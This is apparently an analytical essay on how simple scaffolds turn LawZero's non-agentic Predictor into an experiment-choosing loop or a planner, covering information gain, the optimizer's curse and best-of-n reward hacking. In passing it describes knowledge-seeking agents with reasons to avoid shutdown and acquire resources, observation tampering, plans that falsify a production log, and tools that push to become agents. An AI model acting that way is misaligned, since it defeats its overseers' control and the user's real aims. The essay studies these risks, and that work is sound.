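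Information gain does not always have diminishing returns. Suppose a bottle of reagent has lost its label and is equally likely to be A or B. With reagent A, a test comes out positive if the active compound is among the first 32, and with B, if it is among the other 32. Neither running the test nor identifying the reagent reveals anything on its own about which compound is active, but together they provide one bit. The greedy loop scores each at zero, so it selects a single-compound test worth 0.12 bits instead.

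The scaffold could fix this by scoring pairs of experiments, or by treating the reagent's identity as something to find out. The computation needed to score sequences grows quickly with their length. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes methods that train a policy in advance to choose good sequences. Using such a policy would replace a short, readable rule with a learned one that plans ahead.

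### When the Predictor hedges on the outcomes

All of this assumes that the Predictor can say what each hypothesis implies. For the pools this is easy, since it only has to check whether a compound is on a list. In other experiments the outcome follows from the hypothesis through a long calculation, for example of how a molecule folds around a protein. A Predictor that cannot do the calculation may return 0.5 for every outcome, under every hypothesis and for every design. Then

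EIG(*d*) = 1 − 1 = 0

for every experiment, and the loop has no basis for choosing. It cannot learn from results either. Step 5 multiplies every hypothesis's probability by the same 0.5, and after rescaling nothing has changed. The hedged answers may be perfectly calibrated as a collection, but the loop is blind.

Milder hedging also greatly reduces the estimated gain from a test. If the Predictor reports 0.6 and 0.4 where the right answers are 1 and 0, the estimated gain from a halving test drops from 1 bit to 0.03. At that rate, the estimated number of tests needed to find the active compound is more than 200. The loop would finish earlier, because the results would fit the true hypothesis more consistently than predicted, but it would still run many unnecessary tests.

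Uneven hedging can make the loop choose a worse experiment. If the Predictor hedges fully on the halving test but correctly predicts the single-compound test under each hypothesis, the tests score 0 and 0.12, and the loop picks the single-compound test, which is much less informative. In general, such a loop favors experiments whose outcomes are easy to predict from each hypothesis, and these may not be the most informative. The formula cannot correct for this because it treats a 0.5 from a random process the same as a 0.5 from an unfinished calculation.

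The scaffold can get around this by first running a thinking loop on the outcome questions, or by writing each hypothesis as a program and simulating the experiment. It can also pick experiments at random for a while and put the results into the context, where the Predictor may find a pattern it could not have calculated. An assay may show within an hour what a simulation could not work out in a year, so experiments can help with some questions where the Predictor hedged for lack of computation, as well as those where it lacked data. They would not help with the prime factor, because there is nothing to measure.

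### Tests with language models

The studies below all used ordinary language models or agents built on them, and none used a predictor that hedges by design. They are therefore better evidence about how useful the selection rule is than about how Scientist AI would perform in such a loop.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on 20 Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify a hidden item with up to 20 yes/no questions. The scaffold asks a language model for items that fit the answers so far and discards any that contradict them. The model then proposes questions. The scaffold uses the model's answer probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain, and asks the question with the highest. A separate language model, which is given the item, answers the question. The researchers tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities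 and 100 objects. The table gives the percentage of items that GPT-4o identified, with standard errors of up to five points.

| How the loop chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply wrote the next question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model judged which candidate was most informative | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| The scaffold took the question with the most uncertain answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
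| The scaffold used information gain, without discarding contradicted items | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| The scaffold used information gain and discarded contradicted items | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Across all models and sets, the full method beat direct prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points. It also did much better than letting the model judge the same kind of candidate questions, so a scaffold can gather information well even if the model inside it is bad at choosing questions. This supports the idea that users could add experiment selection to a Predictor from outside.

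Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer ignores the second term of the formula. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking whether a person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is hard to guess, but knowing who the person is would make it only slightly easier, so asking reveals almost nothing about who they are. In a second task, which used up to five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films, choosing questions by uncertainty alone did no better than direct prompting.

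The models did poorly without discarding because they were overconfident. They kept proposing items that earlier answers had ruled out, and they settled on a few items too soon. A Predictor with good probabilities might not need the discarding step, but one that hedged heavily would have a different problem, which this study did not examine.

In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) let language models choose experiments by their own judgment and used information gain only to grade the choices. They built ten simulated environments, from the spread of a disease to moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and gave six models up to ten experiments in each, with five runs per environment. For every chosen experiment, they measured how far its information gain fell short of the best among 100 random ones. GPT-4o had the smallest shortfall and also predicted well in several environments.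 Qwen-32B predicted well in some of them but chose less informative experiments, so skill at prediction evidently does not guarantee skill at choosing experiments.

Background knowledge did not reliably help in these environments. Models often predicted better when the researchers hid what the numbers meant, partly because a model that knew the subject made a strong assumption and kept it even when the results contradicted it. An agent that wrote and fitted explicit statistical models did not consistently do better either, because it tended to choose overly simple formulas when it had so little data. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may choose better.

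In *Model Discovery Agent*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) uses the language model only to propose new hypotheses, each of which is an executable model of the system under study. Ordinary code fits these models to the data, weighs them against each other, and selects the experiment on which they disagree most, using disagreement to approximate information gain. The outcome predictions come from running the models, so a language model's hedging cannot obscure where they disagree.

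Murphy tested the method on simulated chemical reactions, diabetes patients and neurons. In chemistry, the method started with three measurements and chose 22 more, setting seven inputs such as temperature and acidity each time. For a patient, it chose four of 48 combinations of meal and insulin dose, and for a neuron, eight of 90 electrical stimuli. In all three settings, it predicted the results of new experiments better than a language model that forecast them directly, even when the language model had the same experimental data. The comparison did not control for computing time.

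Such a loop can only choose between the hypotheses it has. Murphy's system checks how well its best model fits and requests new proposals when the error is too large. In one chemistry run, it did so after 6 and after 15 experiments, and the error fell sharply once it adopted a law from the second batch. The system can also settle on a wrong formula. In another example, its law after 15 experiments missed the benchmark's accuracy threshold, while a competing method passed easily. Simulation gives definite predictions instead of hedged ones, but their accuracy depends on the models used.

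### Loops in real laboratories

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, uses several language-model agents to search the literature, propose experiments, analyse the data and revise hypotheses. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery*, used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells behind the retina clear away debris, and identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors already used for another eye disease, as a candidate. It then proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how the drug worked. People did the laboratory work. The evidence comes from cells, so the study doesn't show that ripasudil helps patients.

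OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated more of the cycle. In February 2026 they reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, and the companies reported a cost 40% below the previous best.

Both projects used trained agents. OpenAI trained GPT-5, a reasoning model, partly by reinforcement learning, and Robin's agents run on commercial models with similar training. Both projects were also looking for a result, a promising drug in one case and a cheaper mixture in the other, and neither ranked its experiments by calculated information gain. They show that companies and research groups will build experiment loops when the tools allow it, which supports the claim that users of a Predictor would do so too, but not that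 a hedging Predictor could replace the agents.

### Is looking for information a goal?

An experiment chosen for the information it provides can be very different from one chosen to produce a particular result. If the laboratory only wants a positive test, its best choice is to pool all 64 compounds, which guarantees a positive but provides no information. Similarly, a company that wants its drug trial to succeed could enrol only patients who would recover anyway.

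The two rules also create different incentives for reporting, because a rule that rewards good news gives people a reason to leave out failures, which biases the posterior. Suppose ten patients try the drug and it works in five. If the scaffold records all ten results, the weight of the hopeful theory falls from 50% to about 5%. If it records only the five successes as though they were the whole trial, that weight rises to 99.9%. Choosing experiments based on earlier results does not bias the posterior as long as the scaffold records every experiment.

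Information gain does not favour any compound as the answer, since renumbering the 64 compounds only rearranges the pools' scores to match. But a loop that maximises information gain ranks a world in which the laboratory runs the informative test above one in which it does not. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By that definition, the loop as a whole has at least a modest goal.

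In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent that acts solely to gain as much information as possible about its surroundings. They proved that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It does not mistake random noise for information, for the same reason that the question about metal music scores so low. It also avoids traps, which are situations it could never escape.

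That last property is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that expects to keep learning has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, which may include being switched off. It may also have reason to acquire better instruments and more computers. Information gain doesn't measure harm, so a dangerous experiment scores as well as a safe one that is equally informative. The greedy loop is much more limited. It values only the next experiment, chooses from a list that somebody supplied, and assigns no value to surviving to run another. A scaffold that plans long sequences of experiments is more like the ideal agent.

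Seeking information does remove one incentive that worries safety researchers, the incentive to tamper with one's own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a device that lets an agent control what it observes. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the device to show itself high rewards, but a knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it would learn nothing from observations it had written itself.

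However, a badly written information rule can reward interference. Suppose θ is whether a bridge will be standing next year, and the Predictor says 0.5. Demolishing the bridge would settle the question. If the scaffold subtracts the uncertainty after demolition from the initial uncertainty, it credits the demolition with a full bit, more than any imperfect inspection could earn. The formula is meant for a θ that the experiment does not influence. To avoid this error, the scaffold has to compute both terms assuming the chosen action is taken. The outcome of a demolition is then certain in advance, so its information gain is zero. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues raised the related concern that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information. They proposed excluding such tampering from the allowed experiments and having a guardrail reject dangerous ones.

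### LawZero's claim about intervention

Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that their system has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and "no channel through which a user could instill one". The loop described here directly tests that claim.

Suppose a pharmacologist runs such a loop on her own computer. Her scaffold sends the Predictor thousands of questions of the form "if compound 17 is the active one, will a test of this pool be positive?" The questions are factual and don't concern the behaviour of agents, so they satisfy both restrictions that Fornasiere and colleagues suggest for a public version. The scaffold sends the best design to a robotic laboratory and uses the result in its next calculation. The whole process can run without a refusal unless a filter classifies an experiment as too harmful.

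The claim holds for the Predictor but not for what a user can build with it. After a thousand rounds, the Predictor's weights are unchanged, it has no memory of those rounds, and it has no preference about which test the laboratory runs. The pharmacologist, however, now has a system that resolves uncertainty by intervention. She didn't need a channel into the Predictor to build it, because the drive to resolve uncertainty comes from a few lines of code outside the Predictor.

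LawZero's researchers have said much of this themselves. Fornasiere and colleagues note in the same overview that scaffolding can easily make a predictive language model goal-directed. They were thinking mainly of models that imitate the people who wrote their training text. Scientist AI's training is supposed to prevent that imitation, but the experiment loop doesn't depend on it. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues, whose own research cycle leaves the experiments to people, wrote that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query would be a way to turn it into an agent. A scaffold feeds them back in this way when it puts each result into the context.

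Bengio and colleagues (2026) set three conditions on tool use. A tool must reduce the Predictor's approximation error on the current query, its output may enter only as information to condition on, and its use must not train the Predictor to steer the world. The pharmacologist's loop meets the last two. Read strictly, the first would allow a calculator but not a laboratory test, because a test changes the posterior itself instead of bringing the Predictor closer to it. But the paper also allows searches and database lookups, which can bring in new facts too, so the first condition may be meant less strictly.

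LawZero could close this route by refusing to predict the results of experiments, but scientists would lose one of the main reasons to use the system.

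## Loops that choose actions, and how selection finds the predictor's errors

The pharmacologist's loop ranks experiments by how much they should reveal. If it instead ranked actions by how likely they are to bring about a result she wants, it would be a planner, and almost all of her code could stay the same.

### A planner in five lines

A planner needs a goal in the form of a statement that will turn out true or false, such as "the factory makes at least 5% more in June than in May". It also needs a source of possible actions. The scaffold can then run this loop:

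```
while the goal is still open:
    options = propose(context)
    best    = the option a with the highest Q(goal | context, do(a))
    result  = carry_out(best)
    context = context + do(best) + result
```

In the third line, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of the goal under each option and picks the option with the highest probability. It then carries out that action, records the result and starts again. As in any other use, the Predictor just returns one probability per query.

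Programmers already run AI agents with loops about this short. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a program that lets a language model operate robots, and prints its main loop in about twenty lines. On each turn, the model reads the situation and names an action, and the program executes it and adds the result to the record. Thea relies on a trained model to choose well, while a planner around the Predictor chooses by taking the maximum in the third line.

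The answer to each question also depends on what happens afterwards. If the factory buys a machine today, its output in June depends on whether anybody hires an operator tomorrow. The scaffold can account for this by putting a whole plan inside do(), or by stating in the context how it will choose its later actions.

### Setting an action and observing one

The notation do(*a*) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that somebody sets the action from outside, so the action is not evidence of the circumstances that usually lead to it.

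Suppose a factory has high orders in half of all months. Its managers run a night shift in 80% of the months with high orders and in 20% of the others. With high orders, the factory meets its sales target 80% of the time with a night shift and 70% without. With low orders, the figures are 30% and 20%. The night shift therefore adds ten points either way. Somebody who only looks at past months sees a much larger difference:

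| | Target met in past months | Target met if the manager sets the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 70% | 55% |
| No night shift | 30% | 45% |

The first column mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of high orders, because most night shifts happened when orders were high. If *w* stands for the level of orders, the two columns come from

*P*(*y*|*a*) = Σ_*w* *P*(*w*|*a*) *P*(*y*|*a*, *w*) and *P*(*y*|do(*a*)) = Σ_*w* *P*(*w*) *P*(*y*|*a*, *w*).

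A planner that used the first formula would pay for night shifts expecting a gain of 40 points but get 10. For the same reason, the last line of the loop records the scaffold's action as do(best). Without that mark, the Predictor could treat a night shift scheduled by the scaffold as evidence that orders were high. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory likewise asks that a model used for planning predict how its environment changes under intervention, not only which observations occur together.

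Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer questions with do(), but their formal requirement covers only one kind of action, releasing one of the Predictor's own answers. They suggest teaching this with examples from small causal graphs and with toy situations in which a released prediction affects the outcome. They also note that do() is not strictly part of their paper's formal language, and they leave fixing this to later work. A planner needs do() for every action it might try, such as hiring or buying. The Predictor's causal models make it natural to extend do() to these actions, but the paper's accuracy results do not yet formally cover such questions.

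### The cost of looking ahead

With *b* options at each of *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ possible sequences, so ten options over six steps make a million. The number is larger if each step can have several outcomes and the plan must specify an action for each.

Most planners therefore need a proposal model, a program that suggests only a few promising options. If it narrows ten options to three at each of the six steps, the million sequences shrink to 729. A language model could also draft a thousand complete plans, which would take a thousand calls to the Predictor. Or the scaffold could build plans step by step, keeping the best twenty partial plans each time and extending each in ten ways. That takes at most 1,200 calls over six steps, though this method can discard a good plan that starts badly.

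A proposal model trained on human writing mostly suggests things people would think of trying, which keeps the strangest of the million sequences out of the comparison. A developer who trained the proposal model on the Predictor's scores could lose this benefit, because each round of training would move the proposals toward whatever scores highest, including plans that score high by mistake. Bengio and colleagues ask that success for any learned component that selects tool calls be defined as a better fit to the Predictor's training objective, not as an effect in the world. Rewarding a proposal model for plans that reach the goal would break that rule.

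### What taking the maximum does to errors

Suppose a loop compares 1,000 plans, each with a 50% chance of success. Suppose also that the Predictor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. About two thirds of the estimates then lie between 38% and 62%.

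The scaffold doesn't act on the average estimate, however. It acts on the highest, and the highest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.24 standard deviations above zero on average, or 1.62 in log-odds. The winning plan appears to have an 83% chance of success. More plans make this worse, although slowly:

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner, in log-odds | Matching reported chance | True chance |
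|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 68% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 78% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 83% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 92% | 50% |

If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the predictor overrates the highest-rated of *N* equally good plans by at most σ√(2 ln *N*) on average, whether or not the errors are independent.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment even if the estimates are unbiased. The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. Their correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have errors with standard deviation 1. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values lie 1 apart, it is 0.54,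 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. If they lie 2 apart, it is 0.21, and the chooser finds the best option 92% of the time. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave the last two disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05.

The overrating is also smaller when the plans are related. If the 1,000 plans are variations on one idea, the Predictor probably makes much the same mistake about all of them, and only the differences between its errors affect which plan is rated highest. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the overrating falls from 1.62 to 0.51. The shared mistake remains, and the loop cannot detect it by comparing the plans.

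When all plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen, but a false forecast can still do damage. A manager who would shut the factory for a refit only if it had at least an 80% chance of success will go ahead with one that has a 50% chance if the forecast is 80%.

### Why an exact posterior has no such problem

An exact posterior would not cause this disappointment. Let *E* be all the evidence it uses, and let plan *i** be the one to which it gives the highest probability. Since *E* fixes every probability, it also fixes which plan wins. Therefore

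*P*(plan *i** succeeds | *E*) = maxᵢ *P*(plan *i* succeeds | *E*).

The number on the left is the winner's chance of success given everything that went into the choice, and the number on the right is the forecast for the winner. They are equal, so the forecast needs no correction for selection. The winner may still fail, but across many such choices failures occur as often as the posterior implies. In the example above, an exact posterior conditioned on evidence that the plans were equally good would give each of them a 50% chance of success.

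Smith and Winkler's remedy is therefore to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior, which pulls the estimate toward what is typical for such options.

The result holds on average over the situations the prior allows for, so a bad prior can bring back the disappointment. It also requires that the proposals carry no information beyond *E*. If a competitor drafted the plans, its suggestion of a particular plan is evidence, and the scaffold has to include that evidence in the context.

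Even an exact posterior gives the probability of achieving the stated goal, and that goal may not be what the user wants. If the goal is for the production log to show a 5% increase, the posterior may correctly give a plan to falsify the log a 99% chance of success. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar difficulty in discussing how designers should define harm. They write that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system do what people intend.

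### Calibrated in general, wrong about the winner

A real Predictor only approximates the posterior. It might still be well calibrated, but users check calibration over many statements, and a planner acts only on the few it selects.

Suppose the Predictor gives 90% to 1,000 statements, and 900 of them are true. Twenty of the false ones concern plans that rely on a new machine, which the Predictor wrongly predicts will work. The Predictor is still perfectly calibrated at 90%, because the other 980 statements are true slightly more than 90% of the time. But a planner whose goal seems reachable only with the new machine will choose from those twenty plans, and none of them will work. The planner would be safe if calibration held among the plans it compares, so that plans given 90% in that group succeeded 90% of the time, whatever answers the other plans received.

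The guarantee of epistemic caution also concerns a collection of queries. It assumes that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers come ever closer to the posterior on all but a shrinking share of the queries it receives in use.

Suppose an overconfident answer comes up once in 1,000 queries, always as a probability near 1, and suppose no plan honestly deserves a number that high. A planner that compares 1,000 independently drawn plans meets at least one overconfident answer with probability

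1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and whenever it meets one, it picks a plan with that kind of answer. Only 0.1% of the Predictor's answers are overconfident, but 63% of the answers that the planner acts on are.

If a share ε of queries get overconfident answers, and the loop draws *N* plans from that same distribution, the chance that the chosen plan has an overconfident answer is at most *N*ε. For this bound to be below 1% with 1,000 plans, ε has to be below one in 100,000. A modest search around a very good Predictor could meet this condition.

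The bound fails once the loop uses the Predictor's answers to decide what to ask next. The factory manager's scaffold keeps the twenty highest-scoring plans and has a language model vary them, so each round adds more plans like them. Some plans scored well because they are good, and others because the Predictor is wrong about them. After ten rounds, the share of all possible plans that would get overconfident answers is a poor guide to the share on the list.

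The paper's guarantee depends on a distribution of queries that the paper treats as fixed while training continues. The paper defines this distribution as whatever the process of selecting queries produces in use, which includes a planner's queries. But those queries depend on the Predictor's answers, which change with training. Even if errors become rarer at every stage, a search that favors high answers could still reach the ones that remain. The convergence assumption is plausible for a user who asks the same questions whatever the answers are, but it is a much stronger claim for a planner, and the paper offers no separate argument for it.

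### When hedging protects a planner

Hedging can serve the same purpose as Smith and Winkler's remedy if the Predictor hedges most where its errors are largest. Suppose a loop compares 1,000 plans, 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar. In both groups, the true log-odds of success vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in an unhedged estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a familiar plan and 1.0 for an unfamiliar one.

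| | Best of 500 familiar plans | Best of 500 unfamiliar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unhedged estimate | 82% | 97% |
| Real chance of that plan, on average | 82% | 66% |

A planner that takes the unhedged estimates at face value will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan. A Predictor that hedges correctly multiplies each estimate, in log-odds, by

τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ is the spread of the true values and σ the spread of the errors. The factor is 0.96 for familiar plans and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones. After hedging, the best unfamiliar plan appears at 66%, the planner chooses a familiar one, and the forecast of 82% is about right. Here hedging improves both the decision and the forecast.

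If all the errors are equally large, every estimate shrinks by the same factor and the order of the plans doesn't change. The planner makes the same choice, but with a more realistic estimate of its value. That helps a manager who has to decide whether to act at all, but not one who has already decided to act on the best plan available.

Hedging also doesn't correct the Predictor's confident mistakes. Suppose it returns 50% for 999 plans because it hasn't done the necessary computation, and 97% for one plan that it is wrong about. The scaffold picks that last plan. If the Predictor had sharp and correct answers for the other plans, some of them might have scored 98% and been picked instead. The more a Predictor hedges on other plans, the fewer good plans score high enough to outrank its remaining errors.

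A rule that the planner may only act on plans with a predicted chance of success above 90% would screen out hedged plans and prevent many bad decisions, but the plan at 97% would still pass. If the goal is so hard that no available plan really has a 90% chance, the predictor has overestimated every plan that passes.

### Evidence from best-of-*n* selection

Developers of language models have used a simple form of this loop for years. In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* answers, a second program scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer.

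In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained other reward models on its ratings. When they selected answers with these imperfect copies, the quality of the chosen answer, as rated by the large model, first rose and then fell as *n* grew.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explained this pattern mathematically. They rescale the scores so that a single random answer has a score *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *n* answers then has density *nx*ⁿ⁻¹, which moves toward 1 as *n* grows. If answers with score *x* have true quality *r*(*x*), the expected quality of the chosen answer is

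*f*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *r*(*x*) *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*.

They proved that *f* must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although they call reward hacking inevitable, the theorem allows for imperfect scores that never mislead. Whether a score misleads depends on how good the answers with the very highest scores are.

Suppose, for example, that quality equals the score for the lowest-scoring 99% of answers, and that the top 1% are worthless answers the scorer overrates. Then *f*(*n*) = 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ × *n*/(*n* + 1).

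| Answers compared | Expected quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.001 |

The scorer is right about 99% of answers, yet using it to search over 100 answers gives a worse result than taking the first one. A user who searched over ten answers and saw a great improvement would have no warning of this.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop much closer to a planner. A trained model proposed up to 75 short movements for a simulated robot arm. A verifier used a physics simulator to predict the result of each movement, then scored that result for task progress and safety. The program carried out the highest-scoring movement for five control steps, then planned again. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each, with a limit of 200 steps. Some tasks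 required the arm to avoid obstacles or simulated human hands.

They kept the robot's world the same throughout and introduced errors only into the verifier. In one condition, its predictions of object positions were off by about 10 cm in each direction. In another, its simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in a third, too strongly. They also ran a verifier without errors.

| Tasks and verifier | Candidates | Completed safely | Safety violations |
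|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, no errors | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 49.8% | 10.3% to 4.5% |
| All 60, average of the three errors | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 47.0% | 10.3% to 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
| Handing over a soda, noisy positions | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | none |

Across all tasks, selection with a faulty verifier still helped, but with only about half the gain in safe completions and a fifth of the reduction in violations. The reversals in the last two rows come from cases the researchers chose because the effect is clear in them, and each soda figure is based on only ten runs. These rows show that the effect can be severe, but they don't establish that it usually is.

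The most relevant result for the Predictor concerns unsafe movements that the verifier had predicted were safe. Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to decisions with saved candidates, choosing the movement with the most progress among those with no predicted violation. This rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates per decision and 161 times with 75. The larger pool contained more dangerous movements that looked safe and scored well. The researchers point out that no rule based on the verifier's own predictions can remove these cases. This is a problem for any guardrail that uses the same Predictor as the planner.

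None of these scorers closely resembles the Predictor. Reward models are trained to reproduce preferences, and the faulty simulators gave a single prediction without an estimate of its uncertainty. The experiments are good evidence that selection finds errors, but they don't show how much a Predictor that hedges well would reduce the damage.

### Remedies and what they require

The most direct remedy is to select less strictly. Soft best-of-*n* picks option *i* at random with probability

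exp(β*R*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*R*ⱼ),

where *R*ᵢ is its score. With β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches the plain maximum. In the robot experiments with 75 candidates, a moderate β raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier's arm was too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. With noisy positions the gain was only about one point. No single β was best for every kind of error, so a user would have to know something about the errors to set it.

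Khalaf and colleagues choose the strictness with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which finds the *n* or β at which true quality peaks. They use "hedging" to mean holding back on a doubtful score, rather than reporting a middling probability. HedgeTune needs a sample of options whose scores and true quality are both known. A chatbot company can get one by collecting human ratings, but a manager choosing among ways to rebuild a factory cannot try out a few hundred of them first.

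Khattar and colleagues also adjusted the weights on the verifier's safety and progress scores. On the hardest tasks near people, combining new weights with soft selection raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across the held-out tasks, the gain almost disappeared for one kind of error, and results got worse for another.

Several recent papers choose pessimistically, by marking down options that the scorer has little basis for judging. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduced a rule of this type. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises it for rejecting answers that are unusual but better, and reports that its own version keeps improving as *n* grows, in tests where the results of taking the ordinary maximum rise and then fall. The Predictor's hedging is meant to have a similar effect without a separate rule. Pessimism goes further because it lowers a doubtful estimate,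 whereas hedging moves it toward the middle. A plan with a true 50% chance and a plan that the Predictor could not work out both appear at 50%, and only a pessimistic rule would prefer the first.

A user could also check the winning plan with a second Predictor. If its errors were independent of the first one's, its estimate for that plan would be free of selection bias, because it played no part in the choice. But two Predictors with the same training data and design would probably share many errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate in the example with 1,000 equal plans would still be too high by 0.8 on average, half as much as the first. The check also stops working if the scaffold keeps searching until both Predictors approve.

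Whatever the remedy, the calibration that matters is among the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring it there to detect when best-of-*n* selection starts to do harm. To apply this to the Predictor, one would run the planner on problems with known outcomes and check the forecasts for the chosen plans, in addition to the usual check on all the Predictor's answers.

### What the surrounding program can add

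Planners also have an advantage that a single best-of-*n* choice lacks, since they can observe what happened and try again. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this helps. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, the program allows up to *k* attempts per step, and an evaluator judges each attempt correctly with probability α. An attempt leads to a retry with probability *r* = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)α, and the step eventually succeeds with probability

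*p*α(1 − *r*ᵏ)/(1 − *r*).

When *p* = 0.85, a ten-step task succeeds 20% of the time without retries. Allowing five attempts per step raises the success rate to over 99% with a perfect evaluator and to 82% with one that is right 90% of the time. With an evaluator that guesses, the rate falls to 14%, because the evaluator rejects good results and accepts bad ones.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a failure leaves the task unchanged. A planner that writes code can meet the second condition, since a failed test takes a few seconds and the planner can use the result to correct an overrated plan, but a planner that decides on a merger can't try again.

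The formula also takes *p* as given. In Thea, *p* depends on robot controllers and on a language model trained to pick each action, so Thea is only indirect evidence about a scaffold around the Predictor. The Predictor has no training in choosing actions, so its scaffold would have to supply the proposals, the memory and the choice. If each attempt at a step then succeeded only half the time, a loop with five attempts per step and an evaluator that is right 90% of the time would complete the ten-step task in 25% of cases, compared with 82% at *p* = 0.85.

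## People who steer the loop

A person can do the scaffold's work. The factory manager could write down a few plans, ask the Predictor how likely each one is to raise output by 5%, consider the answers and tell her staff what to do. If the Predictor returns 0.5 for every plan, she relies on what she knows about the factory. How safe this is depends on which parts of the work she actually does herself.

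In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished two kinds of software, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, whereas an agent takes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

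The work divides further into setting the goal, proposing options, choosing among them and carrying out the choice. A driver who follows Google Maps sets the destination and turns the wheel, while the software proposes routes and ranks them. The factory manager does all four jobs herself. The Predictor does less for her than Karnofsky's tool would, because it only estimates how her plans would turn out.

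### What each job contributes to safety

A person who sets a goal knows more about it than she writes down. If she asks for a 5% increase in the production log and the top-ranked plan is to falsify the log, she will realise she asked for the wrong thing. She is also accountable, since the factory's owners can ask her to explain the goal and dismiss her if she can't. A scaffold that gets its goals from a language model follows their literal wording, and nobody may feel responsible for them. But a person with harmful aims adds no safety, and Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor.

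When people propose the options, they propose only a few, mostly ones they understand. A manager who compares ten plans instead of a thousand may miss a brilliant one, but the winning plan's score will be less misleading. Her slowness also limits the search. If she spent thirty seconds on each answer, the step-by-step search that needed 1,200 calls to the Predictor would take her ten hours.

An automated proposer can also suggest handing more of the work to AI. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes a tool that must find the best plan for using its owner's resources. The tool itself may be the most effective of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The Predictor doesn't propose plans, so this argument applies to the program that does. For example, a language model could suggest letting an AI agent run the factory's purchasing, and the Predictor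 could honestly give that plan the highest score.

A person choosing a plan can reject the whole list, wait a month, or ask why one strange plan scores 97% when the others are near 50%. She may know that the operator the plan depends on is about to retire, even if nobody put that in the context. A scaffold can also refuse to act when scores are below some threshold, but it has no information beyond the scores.

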